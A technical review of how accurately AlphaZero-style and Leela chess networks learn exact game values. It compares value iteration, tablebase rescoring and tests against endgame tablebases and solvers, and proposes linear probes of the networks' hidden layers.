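A program with a table of all positions would reach that point in no more rounds than the longest game has moves. A neural network is not guaranteed to reach it, because its training targets come from its own estimates, and taking the maximum favours any move that the network overrates. Researchers have long known that this kind of training can become unstable.

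### Value iteration against AlphaZero

Boige and colleagues compared this method with their own version of AlphaZero on Connect Four and seven-by-seven Hex. Both used the same basic network, the same number of training positions and 2.4 million training updates. They trained AlphaZero with 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 simulations per move. They trained each of these versions with five random seeds, and value iteration with twenty.

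One of the two 1,500-position test sets for Connect Four came from random play, and the other from Pons's solver playing against itself with occasional random moves. Boige and colleagues balanced both sets by the number of moves already played and the number still to come. The 445 Hex positions all came from random play.

They used two main measures, where V is the exact value and m is the move that the agent chooses:

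value error = average of |V(s) − v(s)|

regret = average of V(s) − (R(s, m) − γ · V(s·m))

With γ = 1, a move that turns a draw into a loss has a regret of 1, and one that turns a win into a loss has a regret of 2. Regret can be zero even when the value error is large. For example, if every estimate is too high by the same large amount, the order of the moves stays the same.

The agents also played complete games against the solvers from 406 Connect Four openings and 128 Hex openings. An agent's error rate is the share of games in which it got a worse result than the exact value of the opening. In these games, value iteration looked only one move ahead, while AlphaZero used its full tree search.

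| Measure | Value iteration in Connect Four | Value iteration in Hex |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | Lower than AlphaZero at every search budget | Lower than AlphaZero at every search budget |
| Regret and error rate | Close to the strongest AlphaZero versions | Lower than AlphaZero at every search budget |
| Average score against AlphaZero with 512 simulations | −0.09 ± 0.04 | +0.38 ± 0.09 |
| Network evaluations per move, against AlphaZero's 512 | At most 7 | At most 49 |

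The gap in value error grew during training. More simulations lowered AlphaZero's value error but did not close the gap. None of the twenty runs became unstable in either game. In direct play, AlphaZero was slightly better at Connect Four, but value iteration won about 69% of the Hex games.

Some of AlphaZero's higher value error arises because it learns to predict the expected self-play result, not the exact value. If self-play wins 90% of the games from an exactly won Hex position, the expected result is 0.8. A network that estimated this result perfectly would predict the right winner but still have a value error of 0.2 on that position. Boige and colleagues did not measure expected results, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the error comes from the target. One could find out by having the trained AlphaZero play many games from each test position and comparing its value estimate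 with the average result.

The choice of test positions may also favour value iteration, because it trains on games with many random moves and the main test sets come from random play. The second Connect Four set partly guards against this, but Boige and colleagues had no second set for Hex. When they divided the Connect Four positions by game phase and difficulty, value iteration had lower or similar errors in every group.

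Their exchange experiment is better evidence that the difference matters in play. It kept AlphaZero's tree search and policy head but replaced its value estimates with ones from value iteration. The error rate against the solver fell at every search budget in both games. Because the policy and the number of simulations were unchanged, the improvement must have come from the values. In Connect Four, the new values also did better in a plain best-reply search without a policy head.

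A weak AlphaZero could have produced the same pattern, so the researchers compared theirs with an independent program, AlphaZero.jl, at Connect Four. AlphaZero.jl performed at about the level of their strongest version. They also built artificial games with known values, ten for each of three tree shapes. Value iteration again had the lower value error, but its advantage in choosing moves was smaller when the trees were deep and narrow.

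Othello and nine-by-nine Go have no practical solver, so the opponent in those games was MiniZero, another AlphaZero-type program, running 200 simulations per move. Value iteration with one-step lookahead was weaker than MiniZero, but MiniZero became stronger in both games when its search used the values from value iteration.

Boige and colleagues did not test chess or full-sized Go, and the Othello and Go matches can't measure how far either program is from perfect play. They hypothesize that value iteration stays stable because an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other one move earlier. They don't claim that tree search is unnecessary, but think it may help more with choosing moves than with learning values.

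The comparison covers only AlphaZero's outputs. Its hidden layers could still encode the exact value more accurately than its value head outputs it, because training fits the value head to the results of self-play games.

### How Leela's developers correct game results

Leela's networks also learn from self-play, but the developers use tablebases to change some of the results before training. They announced this in September 2018 for a run called test30, in Leela Chess Zero's *TB Rescoring* (2018). Volunteers' computers play the games without tablebases and send them to a server. The server then corrects each game as follows:

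1. It looks for a position with five or fewer pieces in which a capture or pawn move has just occurred and neither side can castle.
2. It replaces the game's result with the tablebase result for all positions up to that point.
3. It continues to the next such position and applies the tablebase result to the new section of the game.

The condition in the first step fits the way Syzygy tables work, since their results assume that the fifty-move counter is at zero.

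Suppose a capture on move 45 leads to a drawn five-piece ending, and White blunders on move 52 and loses. Without the correction, every position in the game counts as a loss for White. The correction changes this to a draw for every position up to move 45. This removes the late blunder's effect on those labels, but not the effect of earlier blunders. If White had a won position on move 30 and spoiled it on move 35, the position on move 30 still counts as a draw.

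The correction labels a small ending with its exact value. If the drawn position with a 30-65-5 split is such an ending, its label becomes 0 in every game, and the best possible output moves from 0.25 to 0. An earlier position gets the exact value of the first small ending that the game reaches, so the network learns the expected result of imperfect play up to that ending and perfect play afterwards. Games that never reach a small ending keep their original results.

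The developers soon extended the range. Test40 began in January 2019 with corrections that included six-piece distance tables, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in January* (2019). By June, they had trained a Test40 variant with seven-piece tables, and this network won season 15 of the Top Chess Engine Championship.

Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) describes correcting results as the main use of a tool called the rescorer. By then the tool also set the number of remaining moves. According to the run history, the developers turned on this second correction, using the Gaviota tablebases, during test70, which started in February 2020. They then added an output that predicts the moves left. Distance labels can therefore overlap with what a Leela network learned in training, just as results can.

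Leela's targets are still not always exact inside the tablebase range. In an experiment called test52, the developers mixed the game result z with the search's own evaluation q:

target = r · q + (1 − r) · z

With r = 0.5, a corrected result of 0 and a search evaluation of 0.2, the target is 0.1.

Exact results can also make it harder for a program to finish a game. In the forum thread *Leela endgame training?*, one user wrote that test30 networks shuffled their pieces in won endings until just before the fifty-move limit, and blamed the correction. This is one user's explanation, but it is plausible because a win-draw-loss label gives quick and slow wins the same value. The developers later tried to make the policy head favour faster progress, but abandoned the attempt because it interfered with another setting.

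### Testing a corrected network against the same tables

AlphaZero used no tablebase, but a corrected Leela network learned partly from one. This affects how to interpret *Road to Perfection* (2021), which tests Leela against endgame tablebases, and any probe that uses the same labels.

The seven-piece tables cover far more positions than any network could store, so good results on new positions in such a test still require generalisation. But those results don't show that self-play alone led the network to the exact values. The correction also gives the value head nearly the same target as the probe where it applies, which makes the value estimate and the exact value harder to tell apart there. When the two do differ in a small ending, the network has probably made an error relative to its training target.

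The correction can spread to networks outside the official runs, because volunteers train their own networks on the project's games (Leela Chess Zero, *What are networks and runs?*) and other chess programs use the data too (Leela Chess Zero, *The importance of open data*, 2021). The strong BT4 networks were trained on games from test80 (Leela Chess Zero, *Networks and Runs*). Test80 began in April 2022, after the correction had become routine, but the run history doesn't list a tablebase setting for it. Researchers can check a data file directly by looking up positions with few pieces that arise from a capture or pawn move. In uncorrected data, some of the stored results will contradict the tables.

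A network from test20 is a better choice for testing what self-play alone produces, because that run did not use the correction. But comparing it with test30 would not isolate the effect of the tablebases, since the developers also changed the starting weights and the early learning rate in test30.

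## How far trained networks are from the exact values

A trained network can choose wrong moves or give value estimates that differ from the exact values. Most published tests count wrong moves, because a tablebase or solver immediately shows whether a move was correct. The main tests on chess endings date from 2021 and 2023, and tests from 2026 cover smaller games.

### What counts as a mistake

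Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on chess endings with three and four pieces. They count a move as a mistake if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, so a move that wins more slowly than necessary still counts as correct. Anderson and colleagues used the same definition for human players' moves.

The test includes only positions in which the legal moves lead to at least two different results. The king-and-pawn example with the kings on e5 and e7 is excluded because, whichever side is to move, all its legal moves lead to the same result. The position after White moves the king to d5 qualifies, since only one of Black's replies draws.

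The test covers nine endings, and Haque (2021) explains the selection in a thesis also called *On the Road to Perfection?*. The three-piece endings are queen, rook and pawn against a bare king. In the four-piece endings, each side has one piece besides the king, and Haque kept six in which either side can win. This leaves out endings such as rook against knight, where only one side can win, and all endings with a king and two other pieces against a bare king.

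Leela made only one move in each position, so the test doesn't show whether it would go on to finish a won game. Haque and her co-authors leave that question for later work.

### Leela with three and four pieces

The researchers compared two networks from test60. The weak one had been updated 60 times from a random start and had a self-play rating of 1717. The strong one had a rating of 3062, the highest in the run up to May 2021. The strong network was also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

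Each network played with its policy alone and with search. With the policy alone, it chose the move to which the policy head gave the highest probability. With search, it ran 400 simulations per move, half as many as Leela uses in self-play training. The table shows the number of mistakes. Both sides always have a king in addition to the pieces listed.

| Ending | Positions | Weak, policy alone | Weak, 400 simulations | Strong, policy alone | Strong, 400 simulations |
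|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against bare king | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Queen against bare king | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rook against bare king | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |
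| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 |

Across all the four-piece endings, the weak network's policy made a mistake in 10% of positions and the strong network's policy in 0.23%. With 400 simulations, the strong network made 714 mistakes in 20.6 million positions, or about one in 29,000, and with 1,600 simulations it made 89.

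In Haque's thesis, search did not make up for a weak network. In four-piece positions, the weak network made about 80,000 mistakes with 1,600 simulations, while the strong network made about 48,000 without any search.

Whether draws or wins were harder varied by ending. In queen against queen, the strong policy made mistakes in 0.30% of won positions and 0.03% of drawn ones. In queen against rook, where few positions are drawn, it made mistakes in 0.15% of won positions and 2.0% of drawn ones. For the endings with a pawn against a queen or rook, the published percentages don't match the published counts, so the counts are the safer source.

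### Decision depth

Haque and colleagues sorted positions by decision depth to find out which are hard. In a won position, decision depth is the distance to mate in half-moves. In a drawn position, it is the longest distance to mate after any of the losing moves. For example, in a drawn position with a decision depth of 5, every losing move allows mate within 5 half-moves.

In queen against rook, the strong network's policy made mistakes at both small and large depths, but a search with 400 simulations eliminated those at small depths. This is probably because a short search can reach checkmate, where the rules give an exact result that replaces the network's estimate. However, Haque's thesis reports that in queen against queen and pawn against queen, a few mistakes at small depths remained after the search.

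Among the larger depths, there was no simple relation between depth and mistakes. The thesis gives a five-piece example where White has a queen and rook against a queen and needs 131 half-moves to force mate. Two king moves win, one draws and one loses. Leela's policy head and value head both ranked a winning move highest from the start.

The number of positions at each depth predicted the policy's mistakes better. The policy tended to make more mistakes at depths with few positions in the ending. Haque explains this by assuming that the network had trained on fewer such positions. But the count comes from the tablebase, and these positions don't all occur equally often in self-play. Nobody counted how often each depth occurred in the training games, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

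Anderson and colleagues used a simpler measure of difficulty, the share of legal moves in a position that are mistakes, and found that human players generally go wrong more often as this share rises. A player who moves at random makes mistakes at exactly that rate. The tests of Leela don't give this baseline, so it is hard to tell whether a group of positions is difficult for the network or simply has a larger share of moves that are mistakes.

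### When a wrong value estimate misleads the search

Search usually corrects the policy, but in some positions the policy had the right move and the search replaced it with a wrong one. This follows from the way the search divides its simulations. In the standard AlphaZero version, each simulation follows the move with the highest score

Q(m) + c · P(m) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(m))

Q(m) is the average value found below move m so far, P(m) is the policy head's probability for m, N(m) is the number of visits to m, and c is a constant. The second part shrinks as visits accumulate, so in a long search the choice of move depends more on the values than on the policy.

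Haque and colleagues examined four positions in detail. In each, one move wins and another only draws. The table gives value estimates for the position after each move, from the viewpoint of the player who made it, so the exact values are 1 for the winning move and 0 for the drawing move.

| Ending | Winning move: policy, value estimate | Drawing move: policy, value estimate | Leela's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
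| Queen against queen, mate in 5 half-moves | 0.097, 0.348 | 0.107, 0.007 | Policy wrong, search right after a few simulations |
| Pawn against rook | 0.284, 0.850 | 0.323, 0.914 | Policy wrong, search wrong until about 12,000 simulations |
| Queen against queen, mate in 23 half-moves | 0.073, 0.271 | 0.070, 0.283 | Policy right, search wrong at 400 simulations but right at 800 |
| Pawn against pawn | 0.356, 0.105 | 0.348, 0.146 | Policy right, search wrong at 1,600 simulations but right from 2,700 |

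The network's estimate is 0.914 for one of the drawn positions and 0.105 for one of the won positions. The researchers picked these cases because something had gone wrong in them, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. But they show that even a strong network can rate a draw far above a win in endings with four pieces.

In the pawn ending, the value head was inaccurate during the pawn race but accurate in the won queen ending that follows. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White wins by pushing the pawn to d4. Both pawns then promote, and White's new queen drives the black king across the board with checks. Near the start of this line, the value head rated White's position close to a draw. After the third queen check, on White's eighth move, its estimate was above 0.99. The search chose the correct move only once it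 was deep enough.

More search can also make the choice of move worse. In one five-piece position from Haque's thesis, Leela selected a winning move for the first 36 simulations, then drawing moves until simulation 80,187, when it switched to a different winning move. Using the result of a long search in place of the exact value can therefore introduce errors.

### From four pieces to five

Haque also tested the strong network on queen and rook against queen. She sampled 1% of the ending's arrangements, which left 830,716 positions with a real choice, and compared the results with the smaller endings:

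| Search | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.009% | 0.231% | 1.857% |
| 400 simulations | 0 | 0.003% | 0.086% |
| 800 simulations | 0 | 0.001% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 simulations | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

The mistake rate in the table rises steeply with each extra piece, but a different choice of five-piece ending could have produced a much flatter curve. The five-piece column contains a single ending, which Haque selected because it is difficult, while the four-piece column is an average over six. Among those six, the policy's rate ranged from 0.01% for rook against rook to 0.44% for pawn against pawn.

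A comparison from 2023 supports this suspicion. Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested both programs on 17 endings, including six with five pieces. They used the same definition of a mistake but also included positions in which no move can be a mistake. In the five-piece endings, which they sampled at 1%, White has two pieces against a single black pawn. Combining their counts for won and drawn positions gives these rates without search:

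| White's pieces against a pawn | Leela | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Rook | 1.69% | 3.70% |
| Rook and bishop | 1.27% | 1.01% |
| Rook and knight | 1.86% | 1.55% |
| Queen | 0.84% | 0.60% |
| Queen and rook | 1.21% | 0.27% |
| Queen and bishop | 1.04% | 0.34% |
| Queen and knight | 0.99% | 0.54% |
| Bishop and knight | 3.41% | 5.14% |

Giving White an extra piece lowered Stockfish's rate in every case where the table allows a comparison. For Leela, it raised the rate slightly in four cases and lowered it when White had a rook and received a bishop. An extra piece can make the win so easy that careless moves don't spoil it. The kind of material seems to matter at least as much as the number of pieces.

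The Stockfish column needs caution because Stockfish's network is an evaluation function that normally works with a search, and Sadmine and her co-authors don't explain how they obtained a move from the "policy". They also set both programs to a rating of 2850, the highest Stockfish's rating option allowed, which may be below full strength. When they repeated the test on four difficult sets and let each program search 400 positions, both made far fewer mistakes and the difference between them shrank, though Leela stayed ahead.

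The two studies give very different mistake rates even for Leela. In rook against rook, the policy made mistakes in 0.01% of positions in the 2021 test and 0.34% in the 2023 test. In queen against queen, the rates were 0.15% and 0.96%. The sets of positions differ, but positions where no mistake is possible should have lowered the later rates. A weaker network or different settings are the more likely cause, but Sadmine and colleagues don't name the network they used. Published figures for "Leela" may not apply to a particular network, so a researcher who wants to probe one has to measure its mistakes directly.

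The four-piece results are only weak evidence that networks will make more mistakes in endings with six or seven pieces. A larger tablebase contains many more unusual positions that a network has probably never encountered, but most positions that arise in games may be easy.

### AlphaZero on Connect Four

The newer tests provide less evidence about strong networks than readers might expect from their dates. Kong and colleagues trained three AlphaZero-type networks on Connect Four from different random seeds, with only 14,000 self-play games per network, whereas AlphaZero learned chess from about 44 million. They then recorded 60 games that the networks played against themselves and compared every move with the choices of Pascal Pons's solver.

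All 60 games contained at least one mistake. The networks matched the solver on 1,700 of 2,165 moves (78.5%), and the first mistake usually came on the first or second move of the game. The networks also matched the solver on 33 of the 56 positions (58.9%) that the researchers had reached by random legal moves. With so few positions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 46% and 71%.

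These rates can't be compared with those for chess endings. Kong and colleagues accept only the moves with the highest solver score, so a slower win or a faster loss counts as a mistake.

In one of the published games, 8 of the 39 moves count as mistakes, but only 5 would under the definition used for Leela. The first player opens in column f instead of the middle column, which turns a win into a loss and is a mistake under both definitions. The three moves that Leela's definition would count as correct affect only how soon the game ends. Two moves after the opening, the first player, already in a lost position, chooses a move that loses a little faster. The second player replies with a move that still wins, but with the 21st disc instead of the 20th. Later, the first player again picks a faster loss.

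The rule makes the agent look worse, but other features of the count make it look better. A mistake was impossible in 10 of the 39 positions, because every legal move had the highest score or only one column was open. Haque and colleagues exclude such positions from their tests. They also exclude lost positions, while Kong and colleagues include them and require the slowest loss. Converting one rate into the other would require the solver's scores for all the games. Boige and colleagues used the same solver, but their error rate depends only on the results of games.

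Because play was imperfect, some game results also contradict the exact values. According to the solver, the player to move was lost in 814 positions, but that player went on to win in 117 of them (14.4%). In training, those 117 positions would get a target of +1.

Kong and colleagues then added a term to the training loss that rewards the policy head for giving a high probability to the solver's best moves. The share of moves that matched the solver's rose to 84.9% in full games and 76.8% on the random positions. The first mistake came about four moves later on average, but every game still had at least one. The value head was still trained on the results of self-play, not on the solver's labels.

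### Board size in Chomp

The same study includes Chomp, a game played on a rectangular grid whose top left square is poisoned. Players take turns picking a square and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned square loses, so there are no draws. Kong and colleagues scored moves only in won positions and counted every winning move as correct, however long the win takes. These results are therefore closer to those of the chess tests than the Connect Four results are.

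On boards with 9 rows and 10 columns, the ordinary networks chose a winning move in 61% of won positions during full games. On 10-by-11 boards, they did so in 47%. But in one recorded game on a 10-by-10 board, the network chose a winning move every time.

Square boards have a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a single row and a single column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. Boards with unequal sides lack this symmetry. If a network has learned a shortcut that works only on some boards, its results on a small board may therefore not predict its results on a larger one, or even on a smaller one of a different shape. However, the evidence for perfect play on square boards is thin, with only one recorded game for each size.

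Perfect games don't guarantee good play from other positions. The networks trained with the solver's help played all 60 games on the 10-by-11 board without a mistake, but on positions reached by random moves they found a winning move in only 29 of 35 cases. A network that plays perfectly from the start sees few positions outside winning lines of play, so it can still be wrong on many of the positions that a solver labels.

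### Value estimates in tic-tac-toe

Testing a network's moves reveals little about its value estimates. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) compared the two directly in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*. They checked a trained AlphaZero network on every legal position in tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to make this possible.

They trained it on 500,000 self-play games with 25 simulations per move. With search, it soon played perfectly against a perfect opponent. Its value estimates were much less reliable. The researchers measured the squared difference between the estimate and the exact value, which can be at most 4, when a network rates a certain win as a certain loss. They report a value above 3 for a share of positions that works out at about 4%. In those positions the estimate was at least 0.73 on the wrong side of zero. (Their list of result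 codes gives 0 to losses and −1 to draws, but this is probably a slip, since they describe the largest errors as wins mistaken for losses and the reverse.)

The errors were largest in positions that the network had rarely or never visited in training. The reported mean squared error for generalisation was 1.44. Always outputting 0 would have given an error of at most 1, so the network's estimates on unfamiliar positions were less accurate than a constant 0.

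Some of the errors were in positions that never occurred in training. Self-play supplied no target for these positions, so learning an expected result can't explain those errors. The estimates also changed when the researchers rotated or mirrored the board, although this never changes the exact value.

A network of the same kind that began its training games from random legal positions made almost none of the large errors. This kind of network can therefore represent nearly all the values, but ordinary training had not covered enough of the game. Starting from random positions is practical in tic-tac-toe, but Grupen and colleagues point out that it is impractical in more complex games, which include chess.

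For Connect Four they couldn't check every position, so they searched for bad estimates. In 100,000 games they made a trained AlphaZero network play the move that its search ranked lowest, which led to positions that ordinary self-play would avoid. They found 52,768 different positions near the end of the game with a squared error above 1. They kept only the failures and don't state how many positions they examined, so this number doesn't give an error rate. But tens of thousands of large errors remained even after the network had trained on 7.5 million games, over 500 times as many as each of Kong and colleagues' networks.

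### Right move, wrong value

In some of the tic-tac-toe positions, the policy head chose a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. Grupen and colleagues call this policy-value misalignment. To measure it, they turn the value estimates into move probabilities:

q(m) = exp(v(m)) / sum of exp(v(k)) over all legal moves k

Here v(m) is the estimate for the position after move m, from the perspective of the player who made it. They then measure how far these probabilities are from the search's own move probabilities with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two agree.

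The measure exaggerates the conflict somewhat. Suppose one of five legal moves wins, the other four lose, and all the estimates are exactly right. The formula gives the winning move a probability of e / (e + 4/e), or about 0.65. A player who always chooses that move has a divergence of ln(1/0.65), or about 0.43, even though the moves and values are all correct. The average of 0.975 for the badly evaluated Connect Four positions is higher, but only part of it may reflect a real contradiction. The individual examples, in which the network chooses a winning move but predicts a loss, are clearer evidence.

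The policy head and the value head read the same shared layers. If the policy head ranks the only winning move first while the value head predicts a loss, the shared layers contain information about the win that the value head does not use. A probe might therefore find the exact value in the hidden layers even when the value head's estimate is wrong.

A correct move is weak evidence that a network represents a position's exact value. With a queen against a bare king, White keeps the win with any move that neither loses the queen nor stalemates Black, so a network could choose well by avoiding those two errors without representing that the position is won. In the pawn ending from the 2021 test, the policy head favoured the winning move by only 0.356 to 0.348, which could easily be chance. Researchers have to examine the activations to find out whether the shared layers distinguish won positions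 from drawn ones.

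## Reading values from a network's hidden layers

A researcher can check whether a network's hidden layers contain exact values by fitting a linear probe to each layer and testing it on new positions. The procedure below is a proposed experiment of this kind for the king-and-pawn ending. A brief search of research preprints found no study that fits probes to tablebase or solver values in chess or Connect Four, but it may have missed something, and it did not cover Hex separately.

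Most details of the design come from *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a study that used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network.

### A probe for king and pawn against king

The researcher first chooses a balanced sample of positions, because most legal positions in Maarten's table are wins for White. One could draw 10,000 won and 10,000 drawn positions with White to move, and the same numbers with Black to move. The researcher should use the same 40,000 positions for every layer and training checkpoint, because otherwise a score could change because the positions changed. McGrath and colleagues used a fixed set of positions from human games for this reason.

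Positions from a table differ from those the network saw in training. AlphaZero's input includes the preceding positions, which a table doesn't supply, so the researcher has to leave the grids for those positions empty or fill them the same way every time. Clearly won pawn endings may also have been rare in training, because in 80% of the self-play games that trained McGrath and colleagues' network, a player resigned once the value estimate implied an expected score of 5% or less.

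Next, the researcher looks up the result of each position and stores it from the point of view of the player to move. The network then processes each position once, without tree search, while the researcher records the activations after every layer. The chess network has 20 layers, and each produces 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 per position. At four bytes per number, the activations for 40,000 positions take up about 2.6 gigabytes per layer. The researcher also trains a probe on the raw input, which counts as layer 0.

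The researcher might use 28,000 positions to train the probes, 6,000 to adjust their settings and 6,000 to test them. The two versions of each placement, one with White to move and one with Black, should go into the same set so that the test set doesn't contain near-copies of training positions.

A three-class probe on one layer has 49,152 weights, more than the number of training positions. It could fit the training labels almost perfectly without having found anything general. McGrath and colleagues therefore add a penalty for large weights. For a numerical label c(s), their probe minimises

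average of (w · h(s) + b − c(s))² + λ · (sum of |w_i| + |b|)

The penalty sets most of the weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. The number λ controls the penalty's strength, and the researcher picks the value that works best on the second set of positions. The same penalty works for a probe that predicts classes.

On the test positions, a numerical probe gets the score

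r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the probe) / (sum of squared errors of always answering the average)

For two equally common classes, McGrath and colleagues score a probe as 2 × accuracy − 1. Both scores are 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. Half of the sampled positions with White to move are won and half are drawn, so a probe that labels 85% of them correctly scores 0.70.

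Repeating this for the input and each of 20 layers, at each of 20 checkpoints, takes 420 probes. McGrath and colleagues plot the probes' scores against network depth and training time, and call the result a what-when-where plot.

### Result or distance to mate

A probe with three classes has separate weights for win, draw and loss, so it doesn't require the network to arrange them in any particular way. Coding the results as +1, 0 and −1 and fitting a single weighted sum is a stricter test, because it succeeds only if drawn positions lie between won and lost ones along one direction. The value head's output has that arrangement, but the middle layers might not.

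Distance to mate is a more detailed label, but drawn positions have no distance to mate. The researcher can fit the distance probe to won positions only, or put results and distances on a common scale. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) uses such a scale to find the best moves in tic-tac-toe, scoring a win after d moves as 10 − d, a draw as 0 and a loss after d moves as −10 + d.

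This scoring works well for choosing moves but less well as a probe label. A win on the next move scores 9 and a win after five moves scores 5, so the two wins are almost as far apart as the slower win and a draw. A probe could reach a high r² by separating quick wins from quick losses while still confusing slow wins with draws. The Connect Four scores that Kong and colleagues use combine result and speed in a similar way. Separate probes for the result and the distance avoid the problem. The Hex labels don't have this problem because the solver that Boige and colleagues used returns no distance.

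### Whose point of view

Labels for the player to move often suit these networks better than labels for White and Black. The evidence comes mainly from Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty were only marginally more accurate on Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves, than on a network with random weights.

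Nanda and colleagues found in 2023 that linear probes work well on Othello-GPT if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty". *MetaOthello* (2026) confirms this for several Othello variants, with lower accuracy in the earlier layers. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) adds a comparison with probes that receive only the squares where players have placed discs, not which discs were later flipped. These probes reach 76% accuracy with the labels "black", "white" and "empty", and 80% with "mine", "yours" and "empty". The placement information fully accounts for what a linear probe finds in Othello-GPT with the black/white labels, but not with the mine/yours labels.

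Results are similar for chess language models, which also learn from lists of moves. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports linear probes that detect where the player's own pieces and the opponent's stand, but not who is winning. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed and false detections, were at least 0.97 for every type of piece, compared with 0.47 to 0.82 for probes on untrained networks.

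AlphaZero turns the board to face the player to move, so labels from that player's point of view are the natural choice. In the king-and-pawn ending, however, only White, who has the pawn, can win. With these labels, "win" therefore occurs only when the player to move has the pawn, and "loss" only when that player has a bare king.

The usual way to balance the sample would be to put a third of the positions in each class and split the draws evenly between the two sides to move. A probe that detected only who owns the pawn could then be right two-thirds of the time by answering "win" or "loss" accordingly. With the four equal groups, it is right half the time, no better than always answering "draw". Reporting the score separately for each side to move removes this advantage altogether.

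### Whole board or single squares

A probe on all 16,384 activations has a separate weight for each of the 256 channels on every square. Combined with the penalty, this can make the probe miss information that the network represents. McGrath and colleagues imagine a channel that is active on the opponent's queen's square whenever the player to move can capture the queen. The penalty might leave nonzero weights only on the squares where this happens often, so the probe would miss captures on other squares.

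Averaging each channel over the 64 squares avoids this and leaves only 256 numbers, but loses information about location. If a channel only marked the white king's square, its average would be the same wherever the king stood. When probing for the exact value, it makes sense to try both versions and report both scores.

Square-by-square probes suit labels that describe a single square, such as the colour of an Othello disc. A result is a property of the whole position, so a probe that read it from the pawn's square alone would test only whether the network encodes the result at that square.

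A more powerful probe could get a higher score, but the score would be harder to interpret. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) describes one for Leela that computes two sets of 32 weighted sums, multiplies them in pairs and adds the products. The researchers fitted one probe per layer to 70% of their chess puzzles and tested it on the rest. Such a probe could itself combine whose turn it is with the placement of the kings.

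*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) gives the same reason for keeping probes linear. It also points out that the later parts of a transformer take in activations largely through weighted sums. These parts can therefore readily use information that a linear probe can extract.

### What a rise at one layer suggests

Suppose the probe's score is 0.3 up to layer 4, rises to 0.8 by layer 8 and stays there. Layers 5 to 8 have then put information from the input into a form that a weighted sum can extract. We would expect this if those layers computed the result of the ending.

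The rise could also have a simpler cause. Information spreads by at most two squares in each of AlphaZero's layers, so the network needs more layers to combine facts about pieces at opposite ends of the board. Plotting the scores by the distance between the pieces would show whether the score rises earlier when they are close together. If it does, the shape of the curve partly reflects how far information has spread.

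A network with random weights also rearranges its input, sometimes in useful ways, so the trained network's curve needs an untrained network's curve for comparison. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) makes this comparison for a transformer trained to compute ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B, one digit of the number N in base B. Probes recovered B^D perfectly at layer 0 and recovered the answer best at layer 9, with an r² of 0.94. This order matches the steps of the formula, but some of the quantities were already partly readable before training. Even a rise in the curve that appears only after training doesn't prove that the network follows those steps.

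A rise in the probe's score over the last few layers is the least informative, because those layers prepare the network's own value estimate. A fall can also be informative. In McGrath and colleagues' chess network, the score for material imbalance peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. The later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or kept it in a form a linear probe can't extract. If exact values showed the same pattern, a probe on the last layer alone would miss them.

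### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues took their positions from 100,000 human games. For each numerical concept, they trained probes on 100,000 different positions and tested them on another 30,000. The concepts ranged from simple facts, such as whether a player has both bishops, to the overall score that Stockfish 8 gives a position. Probes beyond layer 10 could hardly predict this score before step 16,000 of the network's million training steps, but after 64,000 steps they predicted it with an r² above 0.75. A second training run gave similar results.

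The Stockfish score is another program's estimate, so even a perfect r² would not show that the network represents exact values. One of the simpler concepts, whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move, comes closer because it follows directly from the rules. Accuracy for this concept rose throughout the network. But the player to move can often stop the threat or win first, so the label doesn't determine the game's result.

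The researchers also worked in the opposite direction and predicted the network's value estimate from a list of concepts c(s):

predicted value estimate = tanh(w · c(s) + b)

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. When the list contained only differences in piece counts, the weights approached the pieces' conventional values after about 128,000 steps. With six broader Stockfish concepts, material became important at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility became important from 32,000 steps onward.

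This analysis describes the value estimate, not the exact value. Its simplest version would be useless in the king-and-pawn ending because the piece counts there are always the same, so it would give the same value to every position with the same side to move.

### When the probe is wrong

McGrath and colleagues looked at the worst 0.05% of the Stockfish probe's predictions from layer 10 at the end of training. In 12 of these positions, the prediction was more favorable to White than Stockfish's own evaluation, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

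Many of the positions occurred midway through a queen exchange. Stockfish's search plays out such exchanges before it applies the evaluation function, so the function doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's network does have to evaluate positions midway through an exchange. The researchers therefore suggest that the probe's errors may reflect a "difference of opinion" between the two programs. They report that this was the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, which makes it less likely that they picked out a chance pattern.

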